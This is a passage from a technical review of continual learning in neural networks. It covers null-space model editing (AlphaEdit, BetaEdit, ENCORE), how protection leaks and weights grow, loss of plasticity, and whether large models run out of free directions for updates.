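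One result in the same study fits this account badly. On ZsRE, versions of BetaEdit with only one of its two additions scored zero on Llama-3-8B after 5,000 edits, while plain AlphaEdit, which has neither, scored 84.2%. The theory doesn't explain why one addition would be worse than none, and the tables don't include the spread across repeated runs. The point of collapse may depend on small details of the set-up, so the ablation is better evidence that past edits need protection than of how many extra edits that protection allows.

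The benefit also requires each edit to have its own direction. AlphaEdit and BetaEdit take the key at the last token (word or part of a word) of the subject, and in these data sets each edit has a different subject. Liu and colleagues instead took the key at the last token of the whole prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". Even with past edits protected, success on Llama-3-8B was 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. They expect similar trouble when many edits concern the same subject. Developers correcting a real model would often want to make such edits, for example to update several facts about one company.

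### A reproduction with different results

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the released code and extended the sequence from 3,000 edits to 10,000. They closely matched the original success rates at 2,000 edits, and performance was still stable at 3,000. By 5,000 edits, success on CounterFact had dropped to 48–49% on all four models they tested. After 10,000, it had risen to 69% on Llama-3-8B and 98% on GPT-J but was still below 49% on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B.

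These figures can't be compared directly with BetaEdit's because Suresh and Hariharan used the original measure, which counts an edit as successful whenever the new answer is more likely than the old one. A broken model gets about half of these comparisons right by chance, so 49% here can indicate the same damage as 0% in the BetaEdit tests. In both studies, AlphaEdit had broken Llama-3-8B by 5,000 edits.

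The results for GPT-J conflict. After 5,000 edits, Suresh and Hariharan found 48.3% on the looser measure, while Liu and colleagues found 95.9% on the stricter one. The batch sizes also differed, but Suresh and Hariharan's batches of 100 should have damaged the model less than single edits.

Two other groups have run AlphaEdit for as long. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) used the looser measure and batches of 100 in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. Sugawara and Okada ran it on GPT-2 XL as a baseline for their own method.

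| Model | Study | Success after 5,000 edits | Success after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Liu and colleagues (top answer only) | 0% | 0% |
| | Suresh and Hariharan | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| | Gupta and colleagues | – | 72.7% |
| GPT-J | Liu and colleagues (top answer only) | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| | Suresh and Hariharan | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Suresh and Hariharan | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| | Gupta and colleagues | – | 88.6% |
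| | Sugawara and Okada | 97.1% | – |

Suresh and Hariharan say they can't tell whether GPT-J really recovered or whether the dip is an artefact. Their standard errors suggest an artefact. The errors are the size one would expect if each test covered every edit made so far. If so, even if all the failures at 10,000 edits were among the first 5,000, about 96% of those early edits were in place. A model that had lost them by 5,000 edits could hardly have recovered them by learning 5,000 unrelated facts. GPT-J's text was also far more repetitive at 5,000 edits than before or after, so a faulty run seems more likely than a scoring error. The results for GPT-2 XL look doubtful too, given what the other two groups found.

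The losses on Llama-3-8B are harder to dismiss, because Suresh and Hariharan tested general abilities every 1,000 edits and saw them decline over several tests. The MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, mostly after 5,000 to 7,000 edits. A score of 0.1 is again what a model would get by always choosing the same letter, though they call the decline gradual rather than catastrophic. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. As these scores fell, the success rate of the edits partly recovered, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have thought the model was improving.

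Safety behaviour also worsened, although every edit concerned an ordinary fact. XSTest mixes harmful requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B started with the best score of the four models and kept it until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply to the level of the others. The score counts both harmful answers and needless refusals as errors, so the drop could come from either, or from incoherent text.

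Suresh and Hariharan found that the released code for generating text may handle prompts of different lengths incorrectly. Replacing it fixed the output of the unedited models, but models with 2,000 edits still produced incoherent text. They couldn't tell whether the remaining fault was in the code or in the editing. AlphaEdit also failed from the start on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the output of its feed-forward module before passing it on, which may break the formula's assumption that the effect of a weight change carries through unaltered.

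### Did the null space fill up?

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the common drop near 5,000 edits could reflect "null-space saturation". Each edited fact adds one key to each edited layer, so 5,000 edits can use at most 5,000 directions in a layer. Sugawara and Okada report that one matrix of key statistics for GPT-2 XL takes up 163.8 megabytes, which implies a layer with 6,400 inputs at four bytes per entry. For comparison, the widths usually given for Llama-3-8B and GPT-J are 14,336 and 16,384.

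| Model | Width of edited layer | 5,000 edits as a share of width | 10,000 edits as a share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 78% | 156% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14,336 | 35% | 70% |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 31% | 61% |

Width alone can't show whether a layer has filled up, because AlphaEdit can use only the directions below its cut-off, which are fewer than the layer's dimensions. But layers of such different widths are unlikely to fill up after the same number of edits. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 XL still retained 88.6% of its edits after 10,000, which is more edits than the layer has dimensions.

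AlphaEdit's design is also evidence against saturation in the strict sense. Its projector never changes, so it permits as many directions after 10,000 edits as before the first, although past edits make the weights harder to change along those directions. A layer that had run out of directions or become too hard to change would fail to learn new facts but keep its old ones. Llama-3-8B instead lost old edits, general knowledge and fluency together, which is the pattern expected from leakage.

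BetaEdit could run out of free directions, because each recalculation of $P$ removes those used by up to 1,000 more edits. If every edit used a new direction, a layer as wide as GPT-2 XL's would have none left by the seventh recalculation at the latest. Llama-3-8B's layers would last longer, though they start with fewer than 14,336 free directions. Liu and colleagues stopped at 10,000 edits and didn't test GPT-2 XL. BetaEdit's decline on Llama-3-8B from 89.0% to 73.2% might be the beginning of exhaustion, continued leakage or both.

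The strength of the penalty involves a similar trade-off. On Llama-3-8B, setting $\lambda_1$ to 0 or 10 allowed so much leakage that the model collapsed within 5,000 edits. Setting it to 10,000 preserved related facts well but constrained the layer so much that it couldn't learn some of the edits.

### Growing weights

Gupta and colleagues offer a rival explanation for the collapse. They found that the norm of each edited matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, rose with every edit. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the norm had doubled with AlphaEdit and grown more than tenfold with MEMIT, while the norms of the unedited layers stayed the same.

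Larger weights produce larger outputs. In a transformer, the output of every module is added to a running total that the final layer turns into words, so a module with large outputs can outweigh the rest. Gupta and colleagues measured this effect on 30,000 pieces of Wikipedia text. Layer 8 contributed about 1% of the combined size of all the modules' outputs before editing, 7% after editing with AlphaEdit, and almost 40% after editing with MEMIT. They call this "importance hacking" because the edits succeed by giving the edited layers more influence over every answer.

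They also found that editing makes models overconfident. Before editing, Llama-3-8B gave correct facts an average probability of 0.49, but after AlphaEdit it gave edited facts an average of 0.75. For GPT-2 XL, the figures were 0.39 and 0.98.

Their method, ENCORE, starts from MEMIT and uses no null space at all. It stops searching for a new value as soon as the new answer is the most likely one, and it adds a penalty

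$$\lambda_n\|\hat W-W_0\|^2$$

for the distance between the edited matrix $\hat W$ and the original $W_0$. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, MEMIT's success rate was 49.7%, about what a broken model would get. The distance penalty alone raised it to 85.7%, and the full method reached 88.8% with general abilities largely intact. On GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT already reached 94.0%, ENCORE made no improvement. Stopping early also helped AlphaEdit, whose success on Llama-3-8B rose from 72.7% to 88.4%. The distance penalty helped it much less, perhaps because AlphaEdit already penalizes the size of each change.

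Norm growth makes leakage worse. If the protection were perfect, a matrix could grow along unused directions without changing its output for any protected input. But the edited layers produced larger outputs on ordinary Wikipedia text, so the changes must have reached directions that such text uses. If old inputs have a small component along the supposedly free directions, doubling the weight change along them doubles the error. ENCORE limits the size of the change and BetaEdit limits both its size and its direction, which may be why both reach 10,000 edits. Nobody has yet compared the two under the same conditions.

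### Stale subspaces

A stored subspace can also become outdated. AlphaEdit records the keys for each layer in the original model and then edits several layers in a row. If an edit to layer 4 leaks, layers 5 to 8 receive slightly different inputs for the same old text, but their projectors still protect the previous inputs. A step that was safe for the previous input can then alter the response, as in the toy layer's leakage example. The error passes to the next layer and shifts its inputs too. Keys stored to protect past edits become outdated in the same way.

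Sugawara and Okada provide a measure of how far keys move when several institutions edit copies of one model and a server merges the changes. An existing merging rule, CollabEdit, uses weights that match MEMIT's formula but not AlphaEdit's. With AlphaEdit, it put 14% of the merged change outside the approximate null space, even though each copy's own edits had stayed inside it. Sugawara and Okada derived a rule that keeps the merged change inside that space. Their rule should give exactly the same result as making all the edits in one place, as long as every copy computes its keys from the same state of the model.

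This condition didn't hold when ten copies of GPT-2 XL each received 500 edits to five layers, because edits to lower layers changed the keys of the higher ones. The merged weight change differed from the centralized one by 45% of its size, and the success rate was 2.4 points lower. With only one edited layer, the difference was 1.8% and the success rates were nearly the same. The experiment shows that keys change substantially, but because the copies were edited in parallel, it doesn't measure how much protection a single model loses over a long sequence of edits.

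BetaEdit's recalculation wouldn't fix staleness, because it adds the keys of recent edits to the original recorded keys without measuring those original keys again. A developer could instead run the old text through the edited model and rebuild the projector from the new keys. That would protect the directions the old text uses now, but it would also preserve any errors that earlier leakage had caused in the model's responses.

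## Loss of plasticity without any protection

Long training can make a network worse at learning even when none of its subspaces are protected. In a protected model, a developer may blame the protection for damage that ordinary training caused. Loosening the protection would then sacrifice old skills for little gain.

### Thousands of pairs of classes

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave the founding demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They paired 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained a small convolutional network on 1,200 images and tested it on 200 others. The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except in the output layer, which they reset. The tasks don't get harder over time, so falling accuracy on the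 newest task means the network has become worse at learning.

The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. Depending on the step size, its accuracy on the 2,000th task was slightly above or below that of a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. The preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Every task started with a fresh output layer, so the damage was in the hidden layers.

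In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time until it had all 100. They kept training on the old classes as well, so that the network would not forget them. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes the continually trained network began to fall behind, and by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

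The decline also occurs when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers also use to align language models with human feedback. With constant friction under the robot's feet, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. It had forgotten a good way of walking and, because it had also lost plasticity, couldn't relearn it.

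Dohare and colleagues point out that a short sequence of updates may show no loss of plasticity. Most of the protected models in earlier sections went through 24 or fewer updates. If those models learned badly, the protection is a more likely cause than long training.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the hidden units that contribute least. For each unit, the program tracks a utility score $u$, which it updates at every training step:

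$$u\;\leftarrow\;0.99\,u+0.01\,|h|\left(|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots\right)$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are its outgoing weights, which connect it to the next layer. A unit scores low if it's rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small.

The program occasionally replaces the unit with the lowest utility in a layer. It draws new incoming weights from the random distribution used at the start of training and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't change the network's outputs. Because a new unit has a utility of zero and would be replaced next, the program exempts it from replacement for a while (100 steps on the ImageNet tasks). On CIFAR-100, the program replaced only about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512.

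This method eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and kept accuracy high over 5,000 ImageNet tasks. On the last task, the network reached its best accuracy after 10 passes over the data, while a completely reset network needed about 125. So the method preserved useful earlier learning as well as the ability to learn.

Two simpler methods also helped. L2 regularization shrinks all weights slightly at each step, and Shrink and Perturb does the same and adds small random changes. Both worked well on the ImageNet tasks, but on permuted MNIST they reduced the loss of plasticity only within a narrow range of settings.

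None of this prevents forgetting. The utility score is based only on current data, so a unit that an old skill depends on can score near zero and be replaced. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term measure that records which units were useful in the past.

### How training slows later learning

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and they probably overlap. One is that units stop responding. In many image networks, a hidden unit computes

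$$h=\max(0,\;w\cdot x)$$

where $w$ is the unit's row of incoming weights. If $w\cdot x$ is negative, the output is zero and so is the gradient for $w$. A unit for which this holds on every example in the new data is dead, because training can't change its weights. In Dohare and colleagues' permuted-MNIST experiments, up to 25% of units died over 800 tasks. With the Adam optimizer, the share levelled off at around 60% early in training. Most language models use smoother functions, so their dormant units are only unusually quiet and still receive some gradient.

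Weights also tend to grow during long training, which can make each step less effective. If normalization rescales a layer's output to a standard size, doubling all of the layer's weights leaves the normalized output unchanged but halves the gradient. A plain gradient step is then half as large on weights twice as big, so the relative change is a quarter of what it was. Adam keeps its steps roughly the same size, so its relative change is about half of what it was.

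A third mechanism is a fall in effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a layer's outputs really use. Let $p_i$ be the $i$-th singular value of the matrix of outputs, divided by the sum of all its singular values. Then

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\left(-p_1\ln p_1-p_2\ln p_2-\dots\right)$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. The gradient for the next layer lies in the span of its inputs, so a low effective rank leaves that layer few directions in which to learn quickly. Dohare and colleagues suggest that training finds a low-rank solution to each task, and that the next task starts from that solution.

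The fourth mechanism concerns the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of directions at right angles to one another. Near a minimum, each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance along a direction by

$$1-\eta\lambda$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the curvature. The steepest direction limits the step size. With a step size of 1, a direction with curvature 1 needs one step, while a direction with curvature 0.001 has covered less than 10% of the distance after 100 steps. A solution may exist in the flat direction, but training won't reach it within a fixed budget.

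Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that the other mechanisms are different aspects of spectral collapse, the loss of directions with substantial curvature. On the ImageNet tasks, an ordinary network still had many such directions at the start of task 50 but only a few by task 300. They also found that existing remedies, although designed for different symptoms, all prevented this collapse. Their own remedy, which combines L2 regularization with a term that keeps the effective rank high, matched or outperformed the alternatives.

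*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) had already found that the rank of the Hessian fell along with plasticity on four benchmarks. But the evidence that curvature is the underlying cause is still incomplete. Shrinking the weights or reviving dead units changes curvature and several other things at once, so a successful remedy doesn't show which change mattered. Prakash and colleagues' proof covers a simplified network in which the set of active units never changes. Dohare and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made plasticity loss worse. Their three measures (dead units, weight size and effective rank) couldn't explain this because they stayed about the same.

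### Eight languages in rotation

Most of this evidence comes from small image networks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, at the AI company Zyphra, tested whether the problem also affects language models and whether making them larger prevents it. They trained eight models from scratch on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order. Each task was 5 billion tokens in one language, and the cycle restarted after Russian. The longest runs lasted 48 cycles.

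After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, the held-out language. Throughout this training, they recorded the loss on separate Vietnamese text and measured the area under the loss curve. A larger area means slower learning. They also reset the optimizer at the start of every task, so outdated averages from earlier tasks can't explain the decline.

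At first, training on other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. Later the trend reversed in every model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues defined the onset of plasticity loss as the task at which the smoothed area was smallest, and fitted the formula

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\cdot P^{0.8269}$$

where $T$ is the onset in tasks and $P$ is the number of parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. The last column below comes from applying this formula to the exact model sizes.

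| Parameters | Observed onset (tasks) | Onset from the formula (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

According to the formula, doubling the number of parameters delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8, and making a model ten times larger delays it by a factor of about 6.7. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that adding parameters has diminishing returns, but the data support this only weakly. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and is based on eight models, which gives a conventional 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 1.08. This interval includes 1, so the onset could grow in direct proportion to size. However, the formula predicted the onset in left-out models better than a straight line did, with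 a typical error of 18 tasks compared with 31.

The effects are also small. At their best, the 53-million- and 314-million-parameter models had areas about 0.5% and 1.5% smaller than after the first cycle, so losing all of this gain would be a decline of only about that size. The language that came just before the test could have a larger effect. For the 12-million-parameter model, the area was 2% larger after Japanese than after English. To reduce this noise, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated the onset only from tests that followed Chinese, German or Russian.

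For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula predicts an onset after about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it predicts an onset after about 9 trillion tokens, but this figure is only a rough guide because that model would be 22 times larger than any in the experiment.

### Tokens or updates?

Every task in the Zyphra experiment had 5 billion tokens, so the formula can't separate the effect of more training from the effect of more switches between tasks. The distinction matters for a developer who makes small updates. An update with 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each contains 2.5 million tokens. A billion-parameter model could take about 720,000 such updates before the predicted onset if the onset depends on total training, but only 360 if it depends on the number of switches.

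Some evidence suggests that the loss depends on the total amount of training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and all three eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. Switching between languages seemed to speed up the decline. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first test result after 320 billion tokens with the languages in rotation, and after 475 billion with the mixture. Dohare and colleagues varied how often the pixels were reshuffled in permuted MNIST, from every 10,000 to every million examples, and performance declined in every case. Neither study tested hundreds of thousands of very small updates to a large pretrained model.

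### No reliable warning sign inside the model

A developer would like to detect plasticity loss without training a copy each time. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for an internal measure that tracked the decline but found none. Average weight size usually grew, but in the 106-million-parameter model it fell steadily between the eighth and twentieth cycles, after learning had begun to get worse. In the 53-million-parameter model, it rose while learning was still improving.

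Dormant units were no more reliable a sign of plasticity loss. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model went dormant, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the 106-million-parameter model. The 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity than either, yet its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also examined the attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier tokens to use. Some heads came to spread their attention almost evenly over the text, while others came to concentrate it on very few tokens. The even spreading began before the decline in one model and after it in another. They didn't measure curvature, so their results neither support nor contradict Prakash and colleagues' account.

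### Overtrained models

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied how longer initial training on general text affects later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens then scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on several general tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. They didn't see this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

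Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that these results fit their extrapolations. But much of what Springer and colleagues measured is forgetting. They found that longer training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so random noise of the same size does more damage. When a model that was trained longer is fine-tuned, it learns the new task but also loses more of its general ability.

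Their controlled experiments partly separate the two effects. They trained small models on up to 128 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on six data sets, choosing the best learning rate for each new task. In a 30-million-parameter model, very long initial training eventually worsened general language modelling for four of the data sets, but worsened performance on the new task for only two. Smaller learning rates reduced the forgetting, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well.

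Springer and colleagues also proved a version of this trade-off for a simple linear network. A penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point delays the damage to old abilities. A stronger penalty delays it further but leaves a larger error on the new task. So a heavily trained model may need stronger protection to retain the same skills, which leaves it less able to learn.

### Fine-tuning on a few tasks

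Ren, Deng and colleagues (*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, 2026) looked for loss of plasticity in sequences closer to ordinary fine-tuning. They trained a small Qwen model on school maths, Python coding and question answering, with 20 passes over each data set. They found that later tasks became slightly harder to learn, but described the loss of plasticity as limited, even though they used more passes than developers normally do.

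They found a clearer effect after training models on about 100 million tokens of medical research text from PubMed. The longer this training lasted, the more slowly the models then learned the three tasks, but they didn't slow down in the same way when learning more PubMed text.

Ren and colleagues trace part of this to the readout, the final matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. Let $g$ be the difference between the correct answer and the predicted probabilities, and let $W_{\text{out}}$ be the readout. The error signal has to pass through the readout to reach the earlier layers, and the share that gets through is measured by

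$$R=\frac{\|W_{\text{out}}^{\top}g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

averaged over a task's tokens. This ratio fell for maths, coding and question answering but not for PubMed text. Restoring the original readout recovered part of the lost learning speed, and restoring the last four layers as well added a little more. The further the ratio had fallen, the more the restoration helped.

These experiments used only 2% as many tokens as a single language task in the Zyphra study, so the clear decline is surprising. Forgetting may partly explain it. Ren and colleagues also measured the area under the loss curve. A model that has forgotten some of its maths starts with a higher loss, which increases this area even if the model learns as quickly as before. Restoring the readout could also bring back old answering habits. A subject that the original model didn't know, like Vietnamese in the Zyphra study, gives a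 cleaner test.

### Lifting the protection

Two of the tests from the first section, lifting the protection and comparing the model with an earlier copy, can be combined to show how much each problem contributes. The developer chooses data that no earlier update has covered and trains three copies on it, with the same budget:

1. The current model, with its protection in place.
2. The current model, with the protection lifted.
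3. A reference model from before the long sequence of updates, with no protection.

Let $A_{\text{on}}$, $A_{\text{off}}$ and $A_{\text{ref}}$ be the areas under their loss curves. The total decline in learning then has two parts:

$$A_{\text{on}}-A_{\text{ref}}=(A_{\text{on}}-A_{\text{off}})+(A_{\text{off}}-A_{\text{ref}})$$

The first part of the decline comes from the current protection and the second from changes in the weights themselves. For example, areas of 2.30, 2.12 and 2.10 would mean that the protection accounts for 0.18 of the total decline of 0.20, so the developer would look for ways to free some room. With areas of 2.30, 2.28 and 2.10, lifting the protection would recover almost nothing, and remedies such as continual backpropagation would be more promising. The developer discards all three copies afterwards, so the test doesn't endanger any old skills.

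A randomly initialized network is a useful reference for the ImageNet tasks but a weak one for language models. A pretrained model can lose a good deal of plasticity and still learn a new language faster than a random network, because much of what it learned in pretraining carries over. An early copy of the same model is a stricter comparison. The copy may still start with more or less relevant knowledge than the current model, so the developer should also compare the two models' losses at the start of training.

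The copies must differ only in whether they are protected. If the protected copy trains a rank-8 adapter, the unprotected copy should too, because training all the weights would give it an advantage unrelated to protection. Each copy should start with a fresh optimizer and use its own best learning rate, since Springer and colleagues found that the best rate can change as training gets longer. Confirming a difference of 1% or 2% also requires repeated runs.

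A single unusual subject could make a nearly full model seem to have room left, so the developer should test one subject close to past updates and one far from them. A strong importance penalty can also make the first part of the decline large, so a large first part doesn't prove that the layer is full. Giving the new data more weight in the loss would again distinguish the two causes.

### When both problems occur together

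Protection and long training could affect each other in the several ways below. These follow from how the methods work, but the experiments above didn't test them.

Protection may slow some of the damage. Frozen weights can't grow, and an importance penalty keeps weights near their old values. Projection is less clearly helpful, because it requires larger changes along the free directions, which may make the weights grow faster there.

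Protection can also block repairs. Continual backpropagation gives a unit new incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. If the unit is active on old data, either change can alter an old answer, so strict protection must rule out the replacement. If the unit is dead on all the old data, zeroing its outgoing weights is harmless. The program could then project the change to its incoming weights onto the free directions, so that the unit stays inactive on old inputs but can become active on new ones. This works only while free directions remain, so dead units in a full layer cannot be revived.

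L2 regularization conflicts with projection more directly, because it shrinks the weights in every direction, including the protected ones. If each step shrinks them by 0.01%, a linear layer's old responses shrink by about 10% over 1,000 steps. To avoid this, the program would have to shrink the weights only along free directions, which would leave the protected part as large as it was.

A fall in effective rank could also make the count of free dimensions misleading. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs, but after long training nearly all their energy lies along 50 directions. Gradient projection memory would store about 50 directions, and the layer would seem to have about 4,000 left. New data would produce hardly any gradient along those, because the earlier layers send almost no signal there. The layer would therefore learn badly, and lifting the protection would only allow updates along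 the 50 directions already in use.

Some methods both protect old learning and maintain plasticity. In *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (Künzel, Jaziri and Ramesh, 2025), a modified activation function keeps units from going dormant, while a training schedule gradually reduces changes to the early layers. On the ImageNet tasks, the method matched or exceeded leading alternatives in both stability and plasticity. Because it changes the activation function instead of resetting units, it doesn't conflict with frozen weights. However, it doesn't guarantee that any particular old behaviour survives, and that guarantee is the main reason to use a protected subspace.

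## Whether very large models have effectively unlimited free dimensions

The detailed counts of free dimensions in earlier sections come from layers with 48 to 2,048 inputs. Developers now update models with billions of parameters, which might seem too large to run out of room. The optimistic argument runs as follows:

1. A large model has a vast number of dimensions.
2. Each update needs only a few of them.
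3. What the model already knows leaves most of them unused.
4. Updates don't need directions exactly at right angles. Nearly right angles are enough, and the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with a layer's width.
5. A large model therefore never runs out of room.

Each of the first four claims is true in some setting, but the conclusion follows only if all four are true in the same setting and for the same kind of dimension.

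### Billions of parameters, thousands of input directions

The number of dimensions depends on what a method protects. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) treats all of a model's weights as one long vector, so a model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion dimensions. After each task, the program takes a sample of examples and stores, for each one, the gradient of the model's score for the correct label. The gradient of the loss would be less useful because it is close to zero on examples the model has learned well. During later tasks, the program removes the part of each new gradient that lies in the span of the stored ones, so a small step leaves those scores almost unchanged. Each stored gradient takes up one dimension and protects one score on one example.

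Farajtabar and colleagues argue that a permitted direction always exists, because a neural network has at least roughly as many parameters as data points. But protected data accumulate over a long sequence of updates. An update with 5,000 examples of 500 tokens involves 2.5 million predictions, and protecting the score of the correct token in each could take 2.5 million dimensions. A 7-billion-parameter model would then have room for 2,800 such updates. If the program stored only 200 gradients per update, the limit would rise to 35 million updates, but nearly all the predictions would have no direct protection.

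Storage would run out much sooner than free dimensions. Each gradient has one entry per weight, so a gradient for a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Two hundred gradients take up 2.8 terabytes, and the program needs another 200 for the next update. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that the program also has to compare every new gradient with all the stored ones.

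In the original experiments, the method left most dimensions free but only partly prevented forgetting. Farajtabar and colleagues trained a network with about 90,000 parameters on five permuted-MNIST tasks and stored 200 gradients per task, so fewer than 1% of the dimensions were protected when the last task began. The protected network and an unprotected one both reached 92.4% accuracy on that task. Accuracy on the first task ended at 79.5% with protection, compared with 60.6% without it and 93.2% with joint training. The stored gradients covered only a sample of the old data, and they became less accurate as the weights changed.

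Methods that protect a layer's inputs, such as gradient projection memory, have far fewer dimensions to work with. Their limit is the layer's width. In a standard transformer with $L$ layers of width $d$, the number of parameters is approximately

$$P\approx12Ld^2$$

If developers enlarge the model without changing its shape, $L$ grows in proportion to the width $d$. The number of parameters then grows as the cube of the width, so ten times the parameters gives only 2.15 times the width. Real models roughly follow this rule. For example, Llama-2 has a width of 4,096 at 7 billion parameters and 8,192 at 70 billion.

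In the earlier example, a layer of width 4,096 had room for 20 updates that each needed 200 directions of their own. By the cube-root rule, a model ten times larger has room for 44, and a model 1,000 times larger has room for 204. Some matrices have wider inputs, but their width grows at the same rate. Scale helps much more with loss of plasticity in unprotected models. In the Zyphra experiments, the time to its onset grew as roughly the 0.83 power of parameter count.

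### How small an update can be

The second premise has strong experimental support. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured the smallest number of trainable parameters that a task requires. They froze the original weights $\theta_0$ and trained only a short vector $z$, which a fixed random matrix $M$ spreads over the whole model:

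$$\theta=\theta_0+Mz$$

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of $z$ that reaches 90% of the score from training all the weights. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, it was 207 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 774 for a similar task with questions. For BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, it was 1,608 and 8,030. Larger models generally had lower intrinsic dimensions, but their training also differed. Further pretraining of one model also lowered its intrinsic dimension. If each update needs fewer directions as models grow, the number of updates that fit increases faster than width. For example, halving the directions per update while doubling the width would quadruple the number of updates that fit.

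The 90% criterion is lenient, though. If full training gives 85% accuracy, then 76.5% counts as success, and on a yes/no task guessing already gives 50% or more.

Reinforcement learning can work with even smaller updates. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school maths problems with a reward for correct answers. Training only 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

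Part of this improvement may come from learning how to present an answer. In another of the paper's tables, which takes its baseline from earlier work, the same model scores 88.2% on the same test before this training. The results on six harder maths tests are more convincing. Training 196 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 to 53.2, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2.

These numbers measure how much information specifies an update, which can differ greatly from the number of input directions the update affects. In the experiments of Aghajanyan and colleagues, each entry of $z$ moves weights throughout the model. Because the matrix $M$ is random, the resulting change to a layer generally has full rank. An update with 207 trained parameters can therefore alter a layer's response along every input direction.

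An update that changes few parameters can also need as many protected dimensions as one that changes many. To preserve a maths skill, gradient projection memory stores the main directions of each layer's inputs on maths problems. There may be hundreds of these directions whether training changed 13 parameters or 7 billion.

The way Morris and colleagues made their updates so small creates another difficulty. They factor each weight matrix by singular value decomposition, keep only its strongest directions as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and train the numbers $z_1, z_2, \dots$ in

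$$W'=W+U\Sigma\,(z_1P_1+z_2P_2+\dots)\,V^{\top}$$

where the matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed. The update recombines directions that the layer already uses heavily. A protected model would probably have to leave those directions alone, and the same skill might need a much larger update elsewhere. So evidence for the second premise doesn't carry over automatically to updates that must stay within unused directions.

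### Learning in the small singular directions

Two recent methods rely on the third premise, that existing knowledge leaves many directions unused. NESS, which Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, introduced, looks for directions that old inputs hardly use. The program records a layer's inputs on old tasks as the columns of a matrix $R$ and finds its singular values. It treats direction $i$ as free if

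$$\sigma_i\le\epsilon\|R\|$$

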